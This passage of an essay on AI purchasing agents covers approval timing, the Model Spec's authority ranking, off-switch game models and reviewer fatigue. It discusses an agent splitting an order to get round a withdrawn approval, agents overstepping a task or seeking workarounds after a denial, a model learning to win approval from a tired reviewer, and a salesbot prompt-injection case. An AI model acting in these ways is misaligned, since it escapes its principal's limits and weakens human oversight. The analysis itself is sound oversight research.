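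A right to cancel also lets the buyer speculate on prices at the seller's expense. If the firm orders €2,400 of boxes with a week to cancel, and a rival supplier then offers them for 10% less, the firm can switch and save €240. If prices rise, it can keep the order. A sensible supplier will charge for that right. Stern and Greenwood ask whether an agent's purchase should ever be final before the user has had a chance to review it, and how long the user should have. That review should normally happen before the order goes out, to protect the supplier.

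Holding every order would save the firm little. With the order volume, 1% error rate and half recovery assumed for the mandate, mistaken orders total €600 in an average month, and the firm loses €300 of that. If the manager catches half the mistakes during the delay, she saves the firm €150 a month, or about 38 cents for each order held. Under the same assumptions, holding a €2,400 order saves an average of €6. A short delay is therefore easier to justify for large orders than for small ones.

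The calculation changes if one mistake affects many orders. If the agent misreads a product page and gets a whole day's orders wrong, holding them until the manager's evening review lets her stop up to €5,000 worth at once. Without the delay, she would discover the problem only after the suppliers had received the orders.

### One withdrawn approval

At 10:00, the purchasing manager signs her approval for a €2,400 order of boxes, which the agent needs because the order is above its €500 limit. The agent reads the approval at 10:01 and starts comparing delivery dates. At 10:05, the manager learns that the customer who needed the boxes has cancelled, and she withdraws her approval. At 10:07, the agent submits the order.

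If the purchasing system checked the approval only at 10:01, the order goes out. The supplier receives it from the usual account with the manager's signature attached, and has no way of knowing that she withdrew her approval inside the firm before it was sent. The firm will probably have to honour the order.

If the system checks at 10:07, it finds that the supplier, goods, quantity and price all match but the grant is no longer valid. It refuses the order and tells the agent why. The agent should stop and report to the manager.

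The purchasing agent could instead split the purchase into five orders of €480, each within its standing mandate. Commit-time authorization wouldn't necessarily stop this, because each order would have a valid justification. But nobody has given the agent permission to buy the boxes another way, whereas the coding agents that published to a test version had explicit permission to use that fallback. Under the Restatement, a human buyer's authority also ends when circumstances show that the principal would no longer agree. To give the software the same limit, the manager should record "do not buy these boxes" along with the withdrawal, and the purchasing system should check new orders against it.

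Suppose she hears about the cancellation at 10:20 instead. The approval was live at 10:07, so the order passed the check. If the firm holds orders above €500 for 30 minutes, she can still cancel the order without involving the supplier. If it doesn't, withdrawing the approval no longer helps, and she has to ask the supplier to cancel. The supplier may agree at no charge if it hasn't started work, but if it has already cut and printed the cardboard, it can reasonably ask the firm to pay for it.

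## What does training a model to defer do to its use of authority?

The purchasing system can reject an order that lacks a current approval, but the firm can't build an automated check for everything the agent does. The developer's training largely determines how hard the agent bargains, whether it questions an odd instruction, and whether it stops when the manager tells it to. Developers use deference training, which rewards a model for following designated humans, asking before consequential steps, and accepting correction. This can keep an agent within its mandate. Critics worry that it also produces agents that give in to the supplier, or that ask the manager so many questions that she stops reading them.

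### Whose instructions count

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes the behaviour the company trains its models towards. The October 2025 version gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones.

| Level | Source | Example from the purchasing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec | No help with building weapons, whoever asks |
| System | Other rules and messages from OpenAI | Special rules for younger users |
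| Developer | The business that builds the application | The firm's standing instructions, including the mandate |
| User | The person using the application | The manager's request for boxes |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | The tone of emails to suppliers |
| None | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | A supplier's web page |

"Authority" here means the power to instruct the model, which is different from the power to bind the firm. If an accounts clerk tells the agent to sign a €50,000 lease, the instruction has user-level authority, and the model should follow it unless a higher-level instruction forbids it. But the clerk may have no power to commit the firm to a lease, so the firm has to set its limits at the developer level, where the clerk can't override them.

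The bottom row protects the firm from instructions the agent comes across while working. The agent can read the price of boxes on a supplier's page, but it can't take text on that page as an order to buy them. It also can't treat its own earlier remark that "the manager will want the large size" as an instruction from her. People can still give authority to outside text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a clarification that some tool results may carry implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, an agent returning a faulty pallet could follow the supplier's return instructions, but not a line among them that renews the annual contract.

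OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that it reorganised the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, but left the ranking basically unchanged. A new section requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. Another addition bars them from getting around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. OpenAI also moved the guidance on side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

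### What the model may do without asking

Under the 2025 version, the model and the user should agree on a "scope of autonomy" for a long task. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or affect, and when it has to stop and check. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The model proposes a list of bookings, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for approval once before booking anything.

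Unless the user or developer approves a change, the model must stay within the agreed scope, even when leaving it seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope has a time limit and also applies to any subagents. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields such as the maximum cost and the latest time. That record would closely resemble the mandate the purchasing manager signs.

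Within the scope, the model should keep side effects small and prefer reversible steps. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. OpenAI also recognised the opposite risk, that a very narrow scope could teach users to confirm every request automatically. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the 2026 version that balances the two risks. An agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed.

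### When is a question worth asking?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine has a reason to let a human overrule it. In its model, a robot can act at once, announce the act and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the act or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

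Let *U* be the value of the act to the human, with being switched off worth 0, and let *π*(*U*) be the probability that she allows an act of that value. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = E[*π*(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. A rational human allows good acts and stops bad ones. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either way. If she allows the act, it was good, and if she stops it, she has saved the robot from a mistake.

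Suppose the purchasing agent finds a special offer on boxes that has a 90% chance of gaining the firm €10 and a 10% chance of costing it €50.

| What the agent does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Orders at once | 0.9 × €10 − 0.1 × €50 = €4 |
| Asks a perfect reviewer | 0.9 × €10 = €9 |
| Asks a reviewer who catches a fifth of bad orders | 0.9 × €10 − 0.1 × 0.8 × €50 = €5 |

Asking the perfect reviewer gains €5, while asking the weaker one gains €1. In the game, asking is free, but a real firm has to pay for the manager's time. If that time costs €60 an hour, asking is worthwhile only if the perfect reviewer spends less than five minutes on the question, or the weaker one less than a minute.

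A reviewer can also make things worse by refusing good orders. If she catches 5% of the bad orders and wrongly refuses 3% of the good ones, her review gains 25 cents and loses 27, not counting her time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the same point with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't show the toddler an off switch, because the toddler pressing it would be very weak evidence about the quality of the driving.

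In the game, the robot defers only because it expects to learn something from the human's answer. This incentive shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more certain, and a robot that is sure of itself and knows that the human makes mistakes does better by acting without asking her. An agent that reasoned this way would stop asking a manager who was tired and prone to mistakes. Deference training is supposed to produce a more stable habit that doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its supervisor.

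The game also leaves out that an approval grants authority. If the manager clicks "approve" on a €2,400 order without reading it, the click is no evidence that the order is wise, but it still gives the agent actual authority to place it. The agent should therefore ask before placing an order above its limit, even when the answer is predictable.

### A question has to contain the facts

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In its example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

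| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" without describing the code, the user should say no on version 1.0, where a crash is too likely, and yes on version 2.0. The average result is (5 − 1)/4, or 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75, because a user on version 1.0 no longer blocks older code that would have worked.

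The best solution is for the assistant to say which code it has. The user can then decide correctly every time, which gives an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone.

The same applies to the two-year delivery-tracking plan. The manager can notice the mistake if the agent's question states the term and the full price, but "Approve order, €200?" doesn't let her combine what the agent knows with what she knows.

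Real approval prompts often don't tell users what they most need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 of those, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the action was approved automatically. Some users turn on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

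### What approval is worth after fifty prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. As with OpenAI's Auto-review, a high approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence. According to Hyrax, a site for software developers, paid testers refused about 17% of those commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the example of the special offer on boxes, that decline would reduce the value of asking from 85 cents to 25 cents.

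Although approvals given this way are nominal, the manager who clicks without reading has still authorized the order. Ratification after the fact is less certain, because it requires knowledge of the important facts. If she clicks through 40 over-limit orders believing they are routine, she may not have ratified the unusual one among them, though a court could well decide that she accepted the risk if she knew she hadn't looked.

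Approving requests out of fatigue can also grant authority unintentionally, because some permission systems use a person's past decisions to predict or adjust future permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that such a system may mistake fatigue for preference. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A human buyer whose boss has knowingly accepted 50 similar orders can reasonably treat the next one as authorized, but 50 approvals of unread prompts give software much weaker grounds for doing the same.

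A guard that asks a reviewer for approval less often can lead to more malicious actions being caught. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five requests with one that sends hundreds, and describes how the reviewer can miss a malicious action late in the longer stream. Its results come from modelling, without human reviewers, but the figures from Anthropic's testers support the idea. A reviewer who catches 17% of the dangerous commands she sees would need to see only about 30% of them to catch as many as a tired reviewer who sees them all and catches 5%. So a guard could fail to flag most of the dangerous commands and still do as well, provided it kept the reviewer from tiring. The testers' decline may have had causes other than fatigue, so the exact share she would need to see is uncertain.

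As users gain experience, they seem to move from authorizing each act to giving the agent what in legal terms is a general authority that they can revoke. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users did, but also interrupted the agent more often. This kind of control works only while somebody is watching and the act takes long enough to interrupt, so it suits an hour of programming much better than a click on "I accept".

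Firms can also change the reviewer's job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, assigning reviews to people with the right expertise, and dropping productivity targets that penalize careful reading. It also suggests monitoring whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. This would be worrying in a model trained on human approval, because it may have learned to win approval from someone who has stopped checking.

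Deference training doesn't cause most of this fatigue, however. In Claude Code, the software around the model decides when a permission prompt appears. A model that never asked a question of its own could still exhaust its user if the software stopped it before every command.

### Giving way to the other side

The blog post *Whatever You Prefer* argues more directly against deference training. It claims that models learn to be agreeable in conversations where the person speaking is also the person they serve. When such a model negotiates for someone who isn't there, it tries to please the person it is talking to, who may be a salesperson. It may offer flexibility that its principal never offered, hedge when it should decide, or treat a budget as negotiable.

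The post offers little evidence. Its main example, in which an agent finds a bug in its own code and asks what to do without addressing anyone, is labelled as made up, and the post gives no figures for the controlled experiments it mentions. Experiments by Wei and colleagues provide better evidence. In them, larger models often dropped a promise when a colleague with no standing told them to. Those experiments used office chats, but a supplier has a stronger motive to push than a colleague who doesn't want a room booked.

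Weak bargaining would be expensive and hard to notice. The post gives the example of a purchasing agent that accepts a price 7% over budget. The 40-person firm's agent spends about €60,000 a month, so overpaying by 7% on every order would cost an extra €4,200, over four times the €1,000 the manager allowed for mistaken orders. The mandate's spending limits wouldn't prevent this, because an average order would rise from €150 to €160.50, far below the €500 cap, and the month's total of €64,200 would stay below €70,000.

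The manager set the budget, so an agent that gives it away to the supplier is disobeying her, not deferring to her too much. A human assistant can be very obedient to her employer and firm with everyone else, and the Model Spec aims for something similar. In one of its examples, a developer sets up a car sales bot that may offer deals from a catalogue. When a customer tells it to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1, the bot should politely refuse.

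The salesbot example also shows where the ranking can go wrong. The customer is the "user", whose instructions the model should normally follow, although he is bargaining against the business that deployed it. Only a conflict with the developer's instructions stops the model from obeying him. If the developer had said nothing about discounts, the model would have had to infer whether the dealer would accept the customer's price, which is easy when he offers $1 for a car and harder when he asks for 7% off.

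The purchasing firm can avoid part of this problem by passing suppliers' emails to the agent as quoted text or tool results, which carry no authority. It should also write down the agent's goal, for example "get the lowest total price from an approved supplier". Otherwise the agent has a limit but no reason to stay well below it.

### Asking too much and doing too much

An agent can repeatedly ask its user about trivial steps and still do things she never asked for. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that went beyond the task while staying within their permissions. Permissions are usually broader than any one task. For example, an agent with access to the purchasing folder may be able to rename every file in it, but a request to find one invoice doesn't authorize that.

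The same study notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. This is useful if the manager refuses a supplier because its delivery is slow and the agent can try another, but harmful if she refuses because she no longer wants the boxes. The agent can't tell which she means from a bare "no", so the permission prompt should let her choose between "not this way" and "not at all". The rule in the 2026 Model Spec against getting around prohibitions covers "not at all", but only if the agent knows that this was her answer.

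In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI chooses at every step whether to proceed or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or look more closely. In one set of tests, a model's instructions were to ask if the task was ambiguous, the action could be risky or irreversible, or it was unsure what the user meant. These instructions are sensible, but they rely on the model to notice its own confusion. The agent that bought two years of delivery tracking wouldn't have asked if it had confidently misread "minimum term 24 months".

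### The case for deference

OpenAI defends its ranking partly on grounds of freedom. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says it doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If they chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone who used them. The new version applies a similar idea to individual users. A model may help a user reflect on an angry email before she sends it, but it shouldn't act as if she has already made the decision it predicts she will make. This matches the law of agency, in which a principal's likely consent can guide an agent within its authority but can't let the agent exceed a limit she has stated.

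A second reason is that nobody can yet be sure why a model behaves well. OpenAI admits that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and behave differently in a new situation. A model's estimates of its own reliability may also be wrong. In the example of the special offer on boxes, suppose the agent puts the chance of a bad result at 1% when it is really 10%. It would value a perfect reviewer's answer at 50 cents when the true value is €5. If the manager's time for each question costs €1, an agent relying on its own estimate would never ask, and the firm would lose an average of €4 per offer. Until the firm has a record of the agent's results, it should set the threshold for asking rather than leave that to the agent.

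However, the benefit of asking depends on how many bad orders the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of them, asking gains the firm €1 and costs it €1, so the agent's caution leaves the firm no better off.

The other parts of deference don't have this weakness. An agent that stops when the manager tells it to, stays within its limits and reports its own mistakes takes up very little of her attention, and she benefits even if she is a poor judge of box prices. The complaint about fatigue applies to asking her, and the complaint about negotiation applies to obeying the wrong person, so neither is a reason to train a model to resist correction by the people it works for.

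### Firm within the limits

As a middle position, the agent could defer to its principal on the limits of its mandate and act firmly within them. The manager decides what the agent may buy, from whom, for how much and for how long. The agent then chooses, bargains and refuses without consulting her. A conversation with a packaging supplier under the mandate she signed for the quarter might go as follows.

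| What the supplier proposes | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| A price 8% higher than last month | Bargain, or buy from another approved supplier, without asking the manager |
| 10% off for a 12-month contract | Decline, because the limit is 30 days, and mention the offer in its daily report |
| Payment to a new bank account | Leave the details unchanged and pass the request to the manager |
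| "Your manager has already agreed to this" | Look for her own entry in the system, and ask her if there isn't one |

The evidence for this arrangement is indirect but fairly good. Claude Code's users approve nearly all individual prompts, yet Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the agent's plans. This must be partly because plans contain more to disagree with, but it also suggests that people still exercise judgment when they see a whole task at once. Garber and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion. The manager knows what the firm needs and the agent knows what suppliers are offering, so she contributes most by setting the limits and little by approving each purchase.

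The main difficulty is that a mandate's limits are never complete. Suppose a supplier offers 5% off if the company accepts delivery in ten days instead of two. The mandate doesn't mention delivery times, so the offer appears to be within it, but ten days without boxes could stop the company's own shipments. An agent that acts firmly on its mandate would take the discount. It needs an exception like the one OpenAI made for changed bank details, so that it asks when a fact the principal has probably been relying on is about to change. Two-day delivery has been routine for a year, so the agent should ask before accepting ten. The manager can then add a delivery limit to the mandate, and the agent won't have to ask again.

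A strict rule against acting outside its authority will also make an agent miss some good purchases. Suppose a supplier offers a pallet worth €900 for €600 until midnight, while the manager is asleep. An agent with a €500 limit has to turn it down. A trusted human buyer might take the risk of buying it and ask her to ratify the purchase in the morning. The firm misses a €300 saving, but it keeps a limit that suppliers can't get around by inventing a deadline. If the manager finds that she would have approved most of the offers the agent turned down, she can raise the limit.

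Before giving the agent more authority, the firm should test both whether it keeps to its limits and how well it negotiates. Colleagues could play suppliers who plead, flatter and claim to have the manager's consent. The firm could then record how far the agent moves on price as well as whether it ever breaks a limit, since an agent that never exceeds €500 may still always pay the asking price.
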